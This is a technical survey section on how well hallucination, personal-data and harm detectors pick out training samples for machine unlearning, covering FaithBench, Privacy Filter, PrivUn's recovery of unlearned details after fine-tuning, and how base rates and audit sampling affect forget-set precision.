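FaithBench has 75 articles, each with summaries from ten language models. It uses articles on which detectors often disagreed, so the scores are lower than they would be on ordinary text. HHEM-2.1-Open was one of those detectors, which may put it at a particular disadvantage. Still, every detector averaged below 78% across the four datasets in the comparison. GPT-4o and o3-mini are now old, and newer judges would probably do better.

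Worked examples help the judge a lot. Tamber and colleagues built FaithJudge, which shows the judge nine other summaries of the same article with human notes on their mistakes. This raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy on FaithBench to 84.0%. But people have to annotate the example summaries for each article first, so the method suits ranking models on a fixed set of articles much better than scanning a new dataset.

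FaithBench also shows how different meanings of "hallucination" are confused in practice. Its annotators labelled a summary "benign" if it added something that the article lacked but general knowledge supported. FaithJudge flagged 34 of the 84 benign summaries as hallucinated and passed the other 50. The 34 are false positives for a developer who wants to remove false statements, and the 50 are misses for one who wants summaries to keep to the source. When "benign" was a separate option, FaithJudge chose it for only 10 of the 84.

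### What counts as a hallucinated training sample?

A "hallucinated sample" could be a false text in the training corpus, such as a web page that wrongly credits Leconte with 11 titles. It could also be a false answer that a model generated and a developer later collected, like those in HaluEval.

Whether a false web page counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. Kalai and colleagues mention a common alternative, under which a hallucination is something the model generates without grounding in its training data or prompt. By that definition, a model that repeats the page's mistake isn't hallucinating, because its output is grounded in its training data. A filter for false pages would have to check facts across the entire corpus, usually without a source for each claim. It would also need to recognise fiction, satire and history, since a novel is full of false statements and a history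 book may quote a false rumour to correct it.

A false answer collected later may have no corresponding training text to delete, because the model could have put it together from fragments or guessed. In that case, putting the answer in a forget set suppresses a behaviour, as with the harmful answers from outside the corpus. Tracing the answer back to a training text would help only if a particular text caused it.

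### Errors from error-free text

Kalai and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect false answers even if every training text is true. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible false ones. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements come from the training text and half are random picks from $E$. We can use a language model to take the quiz, accepting a statement $x$ as valid if the model gives it a probability $\hat p(x)$ above $1/|E|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{quiz}}$ is its error rate on the quiz and $\text{err}$ is the share of false statements among those it generates, then

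$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{quiz}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes this gap small.

The bound follows from looking at the two ways to get a quiz question wrong:

1. The model accepts a false statement. Each such statement has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model generates these statements at least as often as they come up in a random pick from $E$.
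2. The model rejects a valid statement. The model gives rejected statements as a group about the same probability as the training text does, within $\delta$. Each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so the valid ones can account for no more than $|V|/|E|$ of the total. The rest must go to false statements.

The factor of 2 appears because each half of the quiz counts for half of $\text{err}_{\text{quiz}}$. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny. If $\delta$ is also small, a model that got 10% of such a quiz wrong would generate false birthdays nearly 20% of the time or more.

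Some facts, such as birthdays, can't be inferred from a pattern. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) linked the hallucination rate for such arbitrary facts to the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. They found no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate facts that appear repeatedly, or systematic ones such as arithmetic.

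So even a perfect filter for false text wouldn't stop a model from making false statements. It could still reduce them, because Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the training text to lead to more of them. But a filter that also removes true pages could have the opposite effect. If two pages give someone's birthday and the filter wrongly removes one, the birthday appears only once, and the model is more likely to get it wrong.

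The argument applies to pretrained models, and it doesn't show that false answers are inevitable. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no false statements, but it would fit its training text badly, so $\delta$ would be large. Further training can therefore reduce false answers by teaching the model when to abstain. According to Kalai and colleagues, this often fails because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains when uncertain.

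### Refusal instead of truth

Unlearning a false answer doesn't teach the model the true one, and the model can give many other false answers instead. Suppose a model completes "The number of Grand Slam titles Henri Leconte won is" with "eleven" 40% of the time, the correct answer, "one", 6% of the time, and other wrong numbers 54% of the time. If unlearning removed "eleven" and left the proportions of the rest unchanged, the model would still be right only 10% of the time.

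Chen and colleagues say they aim to erase wrong answers and then supply correct ones, but they only go as far as teaching the model to answer "I don't know". They say they assess accuracy in the hallucination experiment but report no count of correct answers. Any drop in false answers may have come entirely from refusals.

Discarding the correct answer is strange when the detector needs it. Anyone who can show that Leconte didn't win 11 titles has a source that gives the right number, and a language model could easily turn that source into a training answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers then seems a better remedy than unlearning. However, Kalai and colleagues cite research by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) in which fine-tuning on new facts reduced hallucinations at first but increased them later.

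Refusal is the right outcome when an answer is unstable because the model lacks the fact, as with Kalai's birthday. But if the model usually answers correctly and the false answer was an unlucky sample, refusal would replace mostly correct answers. A developer could use repeated sampling to tell these cases apart and leave the second kind out of the forget set.

The effect of unlearning is easy to misread without separate counts of correct answers, false answers and refusals. For example, a model might get 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong before unlearning, then get 45 right and 10 wrong afterwards and decline to answer the other 45. Counting only false answers would show a 75% reduction, while measuring only accuracy would show a drop of 15 percentage points. Whether this is a good trade depends on how the model will be used. It might well be in medicine, but not in a pub quiz, where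 a wrong answer usually scores the same as no answer.

### Using hallucinations to decide what to edit

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, use hallucinations as clues to which parts of the model to change. Their method, HGU, combines a check against sources with a check of the model's stability:

1. It looks up trusted passages for each prompt in a pool and selects the 512 prompts on which the model is most uncertain or the evidence is thinnest. The model then generates one answer to each.
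2. A verifier scores the words around each token against the passages and keeps the highest support score, $\phi_{\text{ref}}$. HGU also runs the model eight times with some of its connections randomly switched off. The average probability of the token across these runs, subtracted from 1, gives a measure of disagreement, $\phi_{\text{con}}$.
3. HGU combines the two into a hallucination weight, $h_t = \sigma\big(a(1-\phi_{\text{ref}}) + b\,\phi_{\text{con}} - c\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function that Vectara uses and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are settings. It flags tokens with a weight of at least 0.6.
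4. It finds the 1% of neurons in each layer that contribute most to the flagged tokens and trains a small gate on each to turn it down. The model's original weights stay fixed, and a second loss keeps its other answers close to the original.

Zhang and colleagues report the following scores on the version of TOFU with the largest forget set. A score of 1 is best. Some scores for other methods come from earlier papers, so small differences may not mean much.

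| Method | Utility | Forgetting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGU | 0.648 | 0.892 | 0.770 |
| HGU, tracing all tokens instead of flagged ones | – | – | 0.743 |
| HGU with random neurons | – | – | 0.720 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0.559 | 0.935 | 0.747 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 0.565 | 0.767 | 0.666 |

Flagging the hallucinated tokens added 0.027 to the average, which is small but well above the variation between runs (about 0.004). Without that step, HGU did no better than gradient ascent on this forget set. But on the middle-sized forget set, gradient ascent completely destroyed the model's utility, while HGU averaged 0.722.

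TOFU is an odd test for HGU, because the answers to be forgotten are correct accounts of fictional authors rather than hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing accurate content for removal requires an outside signal, such as a policy or a record of where the content came from. HGU may be finding neurons that store facts about these authors in general, which would be useful for TOFU but wouldn't show that HGU can remove false beliefs.

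A separate experiment comes closer to testing selection. Zhang and colleagues mixed targets with other prompts, hid the labels and had HGU pick 512 prompts. On TOFU, where 5% of the pool were targets, 64% of its picks were correct, about 13 times the rate expected by chance. Still, roughly 184 of the 512 were not targets. On a mixture of harmful and ordinary prompts, where 10% were targets, 69% of its picks were correct.

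Wrong flags also make it harder to find the right neurons. Suppose the responsible neurons stand out from the others by at least $\Delta_H$ on real hallucinations, but could fall behind by up to $B$ on tokens flagged by mistake. If a share $\alpha$ of the flags are wrong, Zhang and colleagues prove that the remaining gap is at least

$$(1-\alpha)\Delta_H - \alpha B.$$

If $\Delta_H = B$ and a quarter of the flags were wrong, the guaranteed gap would halve. The number of prompts needed would then roughly quadruple, because it grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap. If half the flags were wrong, the guarantee would disappear. In practice, only about 60% of the chosen neurons recur from one run to another.

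The quality of the sources also matters, and wrong evidence can do more harm than missing evidence. HGU cut the hallucination rate (here, the share of text the evidence doesn't support) from 27.1% to 11.8%, as measured by a second verifier it hadn't used. The rate fell only to 14.5% when a fifth of the evidence was contradictory or outdated, and to 13.7% when 40% of the evidence was removed.

After HGU, the model refused 19.1% of prompts about forgotten material and 3.4% of harmless prompts, compared with 38.4% and 9.8% after a version of NPO. But Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the model replaced an unsupported statement with a correct one. In their experiment on harmful answers, the model scored 43.1% on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA before the edit and 43.4% after it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

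## What makes a sample a privacy leak, and can a classifier tell?

An email address is much easier to find than a false statement, because a program can recognise it by its form. But to decide whether personal data (information relating to an identified or identifiable person) is a privacy leak, we have to ask whether disclosing it is improper in the circumstances and whether the model in question reproduces it.

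A minister's office phone number on a government website is personal data because it relates to an identifiable person. But the office publishes it so that people can call, and a model that repeats it does no obvious harm. A clinical note with a patient's name also contains personal data. A doctor may properly send the note to a nurse, but nobody expects a chatbot to repeat it to strangers.

Suppose a table lists someone's birth date, postcode and sex, but no name. Many people share each of these details, but perhaps only one person matches all three. *What's In My Big Data?*, a 2023 analysis of large training corpora, warns that details that seem harmless alone can identify a person when someone combines them with information from elsewhere.

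Most privacy detectors are taggers, which mark the words in a text that look like personal data, such as names and phone numbers. They detect only whether a text contains personal data, and only the types they cover. One example is OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*. Its eight types include private addresses and dates that identify a private person, but not sex. The filter might mark the birth date and postcode in the table, but it doesn't check how many people fit the combination.

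### When is a disclosure improper?

Under a common account of privacy, from Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 article *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, a disclosure is improper if it breaks the norms of the setting in which the information was shared. Newer benchmarks such as *MuPPET* (2026) cite the article. To judge a disclosure, we need to know who is passing on what, about whom, to whom and on what terms. For example, a patient's name may appear both in a hospital's records and in a memoir the patient published, but only the hospital owes the patient confidentiality.

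As with harmful text, a scraped document often lacks this context, while a chatbot's prompt supplies some of it. *PII-Bench* (2025) has separate tests for finding the personal details in a prompt and for deciding which of them the model needs to answer the question. Someone who asks for a training plan may need to reveal their age but not their phone number. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) mentions systems that check contextual integrity across everything an AI agent does, but says they can be resource-intensive.

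Some developers build a rough judgement about context into a tagger's labels. Privacy Filter has a label for phone numbers associated with a private person, so it should normally ignore the minister's office number. A Cisco detector, presented in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026), flags organisations' numbers too and leaves the choice of which ones matter to later steps. OpenAI has also trained an internal version of Privacy Filter that distinguishes private addresses from public ones, such as an official state residence. Labels that separate private from public information help in the minister's case, but changing the policy requires more training, and the tagger's only input is still the text.

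### Patterns, taggers and redaction

According to *Safer Reasoning Traces*, working systems often combine several kinds of detector. A typical pipeline runs as follows:

1. A pattern search finds items with a regular structure. For an email address, the pattern might be some permitted characters, an @ sign and a domain. Further rules discard lookalikes. For example, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, reject a supposed phone number if its area code is invalid, if it is a placeholder such as 123-456-7890, or if the surrounding text suggests a book's ISBN.
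2. A tagger looks for names and addresses, which have no fixed form. In "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St.", it should label "Ben" as the beginning of a name, "Morgan" as the end of one, and "lives" as background. Privacy Filter has four such position labels for each of its eight types, plus one for background, making 33 in all. It then picks the best-scoring sequence that follows the rules, so a name can't end before it has begun.
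3. The developer replaces each marked passage with a placeholder, which is called redaction, or removes the whole document.

Privacy Filter does the same job as a BERT model, though it isn't one. OpenAI first trained it to generate text, then converted it to read the words on both sides of each token. It has 1.5 billion weights but uses only 50 million for any one token.

Redaction keeps more of the corpus than removal, but the remaining text can still identify a person. If a detector replaces a patient's name but leaves "the only vet in the village, treated for leukaemia in May", the neighbours will still know who the patient is. Unlearning can instead use the marked passage as the text to forget and the words before it as the prompt.

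### How often are patterns wrong?

If a corpus contains little personal data, a pattern search can return far more false matches than real ones. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) searched 1.8 million lines of Wikipedia text for contact details from the emails of the energy company Enron. The search found 65 strings that looked like email addresses, but all were ordinary text such as "folding@home", the name of a computing project. The 14 strings that looked like phone numbers were also false matches, and most were ISBNs.

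Subramani and colleagues ran their patterns and rules on the Pile, a public corpus of 383 billion tokens that is much more varied. They checked samples of the results by hand and used them to estimate how many detections were real. Dividing their estimates by the number of detections gives the precision:

| Type | Detections | Estimated real items | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million | 77% |
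| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million | 57% |
| North American phone numbers | 1.28 million | 0.28 million | 22% |
| The same, with the +1 country code | 0.17 million | 0.03 million | 17% |

So about four in five supposed phone numbers were something else. One was 2147483647, the largest whole number that many programs can store, which begins with the Dallas area code. Precision was still much higher than with the patterns from *What's In My Big Data?*, which scored close to zero on phone numbers.

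Subramani and colleagues didn't measure recall. That would have required people to read whole documents to find items the patterns had missed, which is slow and exposes the personal data to more readers.

Patterns also can't find ordinary names. Subramani and others (2023) used Presidio, a widely used open-source tool from Microsoft that combines patterns with a tagger. Names made up 97.3% of its detections in the web corpus C4 and 96.1% in the Pile, according to *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* (Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara, 2026). Many of those names probably belong to public figures or authors, so removing every name would badly damage a corpus. Tools such as Presidio are also too slow for the largest corpora, according to Subramani and colleagues, so developers who filter at that scale tend to rely on patterns.

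### How accurate are taggers?

Taggers depend heavily on words that reveal what an item is. De Bourcy and colleagues tested this with about 1,200 short synthetic examples in each of several formats. In one format, a clue came before the item, as in "This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571", while in another the text was the number alone.

| Type | Precision, item alone | Recall, item alone | Precision, clue first | Recall, clue first |
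|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 97% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Name | 78% | 89% | 91% | 99% |
| Phone number | 92% | 32% | 99% | 92% |
| Identifying date | 100% | 22% | 100% | 89% |
| Address | 82% | 21% | 99% | 41% |

Privacy Filter hardly needs a clue to recognize an email address, but it missed two thirds of the phone numbers that appeared without one. It also missed more than half of the street addresses even with a clue, which matters because a home address is among the more dangerous things a model could reveal. Recall falls as the clue gets farther from the private information, for example when a user says that "marigold" will stand for an account number and gives the number much later.

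De Bourcy and colleagues report that Privacy Filter reached 94% precision and 98% recall on PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic benchmark. Uppala (2026) tested it independently in *OpenAI Privacy Filter* and measured lower scores. On AI4Privacy, a related synthetic dataset, precision was 86% and recall 85%. On synthetic medical questions from the SPY dataset, recall was similar at 82%, but precision was only 32%. On English financial text, precision was 64% and recall 49%. Privacy Filter still beat Presidio on every dataset of personal data where Uppala compared them, but GPT-4o did better than Privacy Filter on the medical, legal and financial texts.

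Some of the gap arises because Uppala counts a detection as correct only if it starts and ends in exactly the right place, whereas the PII-Masking-300k figures are based on individual tokens. The definition of personal data explains more of it, at least for SPY, which labels only details about the person asking the question. If a patient mentions her doctor's name, a tagger that marks the name has made an error by SPY's labels. When de Bourcy and colleagues trained Privacy Filter further on a tenth of SPY's training data, token-level precision rose from 41% to 96%.

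### The labels disagree too

Many datasets for testing these detectors follow incompatible labeling rules. *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) combines ten of them by translating more than 80 labels into 48 common types. This makes the label names match, but two datasets that both label phone numbers can still differ on whether a company's number counts.

Hsu and Berlin went further and relabelled the data. They wrote detailed rules for 12 types of identifier, had GPT-5 Mini apply them to 77 public datasets, and trained an encoder with 141 million weights on the results. They also relabelled two test sets, which shows how much a score depends on the rules. In the AI4Privacy sentence "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", the code was originally labelled as a passport number. Under the new rules it isn't, because nothing in the sentence suggests a passport.

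For each detector and type of data, Hsu and Berlin set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. On the same AI4Privacy texts and at the same threshold, their own detector found 92% of the Social Security numbers according to the new labels, but only 24% according to the original ones. For email addresses, which can be identified by their form alone, it found at least 99.9% with either set of labels.

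Some of the new labels are questionable, however. Hsu and Berlin used two other language models to check a sample of the labels they had removed from AI4Privacy, and the models' judgements matched the new rules only 68% and 72% of the time. Some of the mismatches were foreign identifiers recognisable by their format, such as a Swiss social security number. Their detector also works less well in some languages. On cases where both sets of labels agreed, it found every credit card, Social Security and tax number in English, but only about 65% in Hindi and Telugu.

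Names raise the same problem of definition. Uppala tested Privacy Filter on people's names in MultiCoNER, a general benchmark for tagging names, and got an F1 of 0.40 in English, 0.04 in Farsi and 0.03 in Ukrainian. But Privacy Filter is meant to mark private people, so it may be correct to ignore a famous footballer's name. De Bourcy and colleagues report a recall of 89% on synthetic personal data in Russian, which uses the same script as Ukrainian. Still, the large differences between languages in Uppala's test are a reason to check a detector in each language before using it.

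### A diagnosis needs a patient

Some personal data is sensitive because of what it reveals about someone, such as an illness or a conviction. A detector has to recognise the sensitive fact, find an identifiable person and establish that the fact is about that person. Minamoto and colleagues tried this on Japanese web pages, using the definition of such data in Japan's data protection law.

They began with 2.61 million texts, kept the 1.06 million in which a tagger found a name, and used language models to pick out sensitive ones. They then trained several classifiers on 954 sensitive texts about medical history, crime or disability and 8,586 harmless texts. The best classifier, a ModernBERT model, had precision and recall above 95% in cross-validation, which uses each part of the data in turn as the test set.

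Minamoto and colleagues ran the classifier on the larger collection and had two people check 150 of the flagged texts. One annotator judged only 47% to be sensitive, and the other 45%. Nearly all the rest were about a relevant subject, such as medical care or welfare for disabled people, but didn't contain sensitive information about an identifiable person. The classifier had learned to recognise medical texts, but not to distinguish a patient's record from a page about the disease.

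The harmless training examples may have made this worse. Minamoto and colleagues used only texts that two small language models had both labelled harmless, which probably left out many of the difficult ones. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, did better without any special training, reaching a precision of about 70%. Minamoto and colleagues suggest using a fast classifier to find texts on sensitive subjects and a stronger model to check whether they concern a real person. Speed matters because they estimate ModernBERT would need more than a month on eight processors to classify all 184 million texts in their corpus, though they hadn't optimised it.

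### What counts in law

The GDPR defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so it isn't limited to the eight or twelve types on a detector's list. The table with the birth date, postcode and sex could count as personal data without containing a name. A deletion request also concerns a particular person, but a tagger sorts what it finds by type, so it might find every phone number in a corpus without showing which ones belong to the person who made the request.

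Under Japanese law, whether information is protected can depend on facts that a detector can't find in the text. Minamoto and colleagues explain that information about a living person remains protected even after a newspaper or website has published it, but information about someone who has died is not covered. The same sentence about a patient could therefore be protected or not, depending on whether the patient is alive. The law treats a conviction or an illness as sensitive, but not information that only hints at a sensitive fact, such as the purchase of a book about religion.

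Whether collecting data is legal can also depend on who collects it. Collecting sensitive information generally requires the person's consent in Japan, but Minamoto and colleagues could rely on an exception for academic research. A company that scraped the same pages might not qualify for an exception. In June 2023, Japan's data protection regulator warned OpenAI to keep sensitive information out of its training data, and to delete or appropriately process any that got in.

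De Bourcy and colleagues say that Privacy Filter doesn't replace a legal determination or guarantee compliance or anonymity. A flag is a good reason for someone to look at a text, but neither a flag nor its absence establishes whether the developer must delete the text.

### When does a model leak a text?

So far, the model has played no part. A phone number in the training corpus leaks only if the model can produce it, which depends on the model and the prompt as well as the number. Let $x$ be the text before the number, called the prefix, and let $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ be the tokens of the number itself, called the suffix. The probability that the model continues the prefix with exactly this suffix is

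$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

The text is extractable if this probability is at least some chosen cut-off $\tau$.

Suppose the prefix is "You can reach Maria Lopez on" and her number has three tokens, "555", "01" and "42". If a model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, each given the text before it, the whole number has a probability of $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.288$. This is above a cut-off of 0.1, so the number is extractable. A second model might give the same tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Their product is 0.001, so the number isn't extractable from that model at the same cut-off.

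The second model can still leak the number. Someone who samples 1,000 answers has about a 63% chance of seeing it at least once ($1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$), so the cut-off has to reflect how many attempts an attacker could make. The attacker would also need a way to recognise the right number among the wrong ones.

Many experiments use a simpler test, greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. This test can miss a leak. If the first model gave "43" a probability of 0.5 as the last token, greedy decoding would produce the wrong number every time, but random sampling would produce the right one in more than a quarter of attempts.

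Subramani and colleagues tested how much personal data Pythia models would reproduce from the Pile, their training set. For each of 483 items they had checked by hand, they gave the models up to 80 tokens of the preceding text and used greedy decoding to generate what came next. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion weights, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, while the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. The largest model reproduced nearly 20% of the email addresses but at most 5% of the phone numbers.

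So a detector that correctly flagged all 483 items would have found personal data every time, but only about one in seven of those items was a leak by this test. The true share is probably higher, because other prompts or random sampling might have extracted more. The same items would also give different results with another model. A developer filtering data before training can't run this test and has to treat every item as a possible leak.

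### Personal data that comes back after unlearning

A low probability after unlearning can also be misleading, because the model may still contain the information in an easily restored form. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PrivUn*, using the 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2. (They are not the Chen, Wang and colleagues who proposed the forget-set pipeline in 2024.) They trained the model on news articles and personal details from the Enron emails, then applied 19 unlearning methods. In the experiment below, the forget set contained a fifth of the personal details.

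The researchers tried to recover the details by asking for them directly, by putting a few examples in the prompt, and by fine-tuning the model on 50 samples. The first two rows of the table give the share of all the details that they recovered, and the other rows give the share of details in the forget set that they recovered.

| Version | Direct question | Examples in prompt | After fine-tuning | Score on news questions |
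|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| Trained without the details | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% | 26.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.5% | 0.2% | 56.8% | 23.8 |
| RMU | 0% | 0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |
| Trained to answer "I don't know" | 16.7% | 32.6% | 67.7% | 29.0 |

Gradient ascent looks almost perfect if we only ask direct questions, but a little fine-tuning brings back more than half of the details. The researchers call this **shallow forgetting**. They compared the models layer by layer and found that methods such as NPO mainly change the last few layers. RMU changes deeper layers and resists fine-tuning much better, but the model loses most of its ability to answer questions about the news.

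The model trained without the details is the right comparison, and it still produced 13% of them after fine-tuning. Some may have been guesses, since company email addresses often follow a pattern based on the person's name. The Enron emails may also have been in Llama's original training data, since they have been public for years and the researchers repeated only the later training on news and emails. Neither explanation accounts for the gap between 13% and 54%.

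The last row is surprising because teaching a model to decline seems a natural way to protect privacy. Ishibashi and Shimodaira (2023), in *Knowledge Sanitization of Large Language Models*, point out that a model that only forgets John Smith's address may invent another, so they trained models to say "I don't know" instead. In the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA, accuracy on the questions to be forgotten fell from 74% to 7%, while accuracy on other questions stayed at about 50%. But they tested trivia answers, such as the author of a poem, and each experiment used only five answers, with 16 training questions per answer. In *PrivUn*, training a model to decline failed to protect the details even against direct questions.

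*PrivUn* also has a more encouraging result for incomplete forget sets. After gradient ascent, details outside the forget set were just as hard to retrieve as those inside it, with 0.4% recovered by direct questions and 54.7% after fine-tuning. The researchers call this a ripple effect. It was strongest for details whose gradients resembled those of the forget set, with a correlation of 0.73, and was unrelated to who had emailed whom. When the forget set was the 10% of details with the most typical gradients, fine-tuning recovered only 32%, about the same as with a randomly chosen half.

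The ripple effect may have a simpler cause. Every question in the Enron test has the same form, "Tell me the [type of detail] of [person]", so the model may have partly learned not to answer questions of that form. If so, a forget set of private phone numbers could also stop the model from giving out the minister's office number. The researchers measured side effects with news questions and general knowledge, which wouldn't reveal this damage. A better retain set would include contact details that the model is supposed to give.

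## How many flagged samples are wrong, and how can one find out?

Detectors for harm, hallucination and personal data make mistakes, and the share of mistakes in a forget set depends heavily on how common the unwanted text is. Suppose 1,000 of the 1,000,000 documents in a corpus are harmful, and a classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 950 of the harmful documents and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. The forget set then has 10,940 documents and a precision of only 8.7%.

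Let $\pi$ be the base rate (the share of the corpus that truly belongs in the forget set), $R$ the recall and $F$ the false positive rate. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

On a test set that was half harmful, the same classifier would have a precision of 99%. Chatbot logs fall in between. Annotators labelled fewer than 7% of the real user prompts in ToxicChat unsafe, according to *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026). At a base rate of 7%, the classifier's precision would be 88%. The same effect lowers the precision of O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list from 58% on test papers to perhaps 11% on web pages.

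Developers rarely know the base rate, and the share of flagged documents is a poor estimate of it. In the example, the classifier flags 1.1% of the corpus, eleven times the true share. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues report in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) that Perspective API gives 0.6% of the documents in the web corpus C4 a toxicity score of at least 0.5. If Perspective had a false positive rate of 0.6% on web pages, it would flag the same share of a corpus with no toxic documents.

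### Raising the threshold or adding a classifier

Suppose a higher threshold lowers recall to 80% and the false positive rate to 0.1%. The classifier now finds 800 harmful documents and flags 999 harmless ones, so precision rises to 44%. The higher threshold avoids 8,991 false positives but misses 150 more harmful documents, which is about 60 false positives avoided for each additional miss. The lower threshold is therefore better only if missing a harmful document is at least 60 times as bad as removing a harmless one.

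The best classifier can also change with the base rate. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models that moderate content, weighs misses against false alarms in this way. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest weighted error when at most 5% of the content was harmful, while Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest in most other conditions. A developer who chooses a classifier by its rank on a balanced test set may therefore pick the wrong one for a web corpus.

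Another option is to keep the lower threshold and run a second classifier on the flagged documents. Suppose it also has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's. It would flag about 902 of the 950 harmful documents and 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Precision and recall would both be 90%.

But those 9,990 harmless documents differ from typical ones, because something in them, such as a quoted slur in a news report, triggered the first classifier and may well trigger the second. Classifiers trained on the same labels are especially likely to share mistakes, as are a classifier and the model that labelled its training data, such as HarmFormer and GPT-4o. If the second classifier flagged 30% of the first one's false positives instead of 1%, about 3,000 would remain and precision would be only 23%. A second check is more useful if it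 uses different information, such as which website a document came from.

Long harmless documents are more likely to be wrongly removed if one flagged chunk is enough to remove the whole document, as in O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless chunks, it will flag a harmless document of 20 chunks about 9.5% of the time ($1-0.995^{20} \approx 0.095$). In a corpus of a million documents of this length, it would flag about 95,000 harmless ones, and precision would fall to around 1%. Keeping the false-positive rate at 1% per document would require a rate of about 0.05% per chunk.

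This calculation assumes that mistakes on different chunks are independent. Chunks of the same document are often similar, so the true rate is probably between 0.5% and 9.5%. A developer should measure it on whole documents of realistic length.

### Auditing the documents that weren't flagged

Precision is fairly easy to measure because people only have to read a sample of the flagged documents. If they read 400 and judge 35 harmful, precision is probably between 6% and 12%.

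Recall is much harder to estimate. In the first example, the classifier misses 50 harmful documents among 989,060 unflagged ones. If people read a random sample of 3,000 unflagged documents, there is about an 86% chance that the sample will contain none of the 50.

Finding no harmful documents among the 3,000 audited also proves very little. If a share $p$ of the unflagged documents were harmful, the chance of finding none would be $(1-p)^{3000}$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about 0.1%. At 95% confidence, the audit therefore rules out only shares above about 0.1%, or about 990 misses among the 989,060 unflagged documents. The classifier's recall is 95%, but the audit can show only that it is at least 49%. To lower the limit to 50 misses, people would have to read about 59,000 documents without finding a harmful one.

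One way to find misses with less reading is to sample documents that scored just below the threshold, where misses are probably most common. This is a good way to decide whether the threshold is too high, but it can't reveal how many harmful documents scored near zero. **Stratified sampling** covers both. The developer sorts the unflagged documents into groups by score and has people read some from every group, with more from groups where misses seem likely. The estimated number of misses is

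$$\hat{M} = \sum_h N_h \frac{m_h}{n_h},$$

where group $h$ has $N_h$ documents, of which people read $n_h$ and find $m_h$ harmful.

Suppose 40 of the 50 misses are among the 10,000 documents just below the threshold and the other 10 are scattered among the remaining 979,060. If people read 500 documents from the first group and 2,500 from the second, the estimate has a standard error of about 68 misses, compared with about 128 if they read 3,000 documents picked at random from both groups combined. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes sampling the groups separately in this way for online platforms. It points out that a poor classifier makes the sampling less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people still make the final decision. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) favours importance sampling, in which each document has its own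 chance of selection and is weighted by the inverse of that chance.

Neither method can rule out a large group of low-scoring misses. If people read 2,500 documents from the second group and found nothing harmful, that group could still contain nearly 1,200 misses at 95% confidence. This limit is higher than the one from the random sample because some of the documents people read came from the first group. A developer who suspects that the classifier misses a whole type of text, such as hazardous methods described in everyday words, should search for that type directly.

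### Errors in the labels

These estimates also assume that the labels are right. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, looked for label errors in 11 datasets built from well-known collections such as BeaverTails. Their algorithm assumes that similar texts have the same true label, so it treats a label as suspect if it differs from those of similar texts. It found errors in an average of 6.16% of labels, ranging from 2.2% for obscenity in Jigsaw's Civil Comments to 15.1% in a set of Anthropic dialogues. One question-and-answer pair in BeaverTails was labelled "unsafe" even though the answer was "You cannot legally hack Amazon to get free books."

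People checked only some of these corrections, so the figures are rough and may well be too low. For BeaverTails, the algorithm corrected 7% of the labels, but Zhu and colleagues estimated that 11% to 15% were wrong.

Cleaning the labels improved the classifiers, though some comparisons favour the cleaned data because the same algorithm had cleaned the test set. In a fairer test, in-house annotators settled the disputed labels in a sample of 2,000 comments. Training on the cleaned labels instead of the original ones raised BERT's F1 for toxicity from 47.3 to 53.9. On BeaverTails pairs whose original and cleaned labels agreed, BERT's accuracy rose by only 0.4 points.

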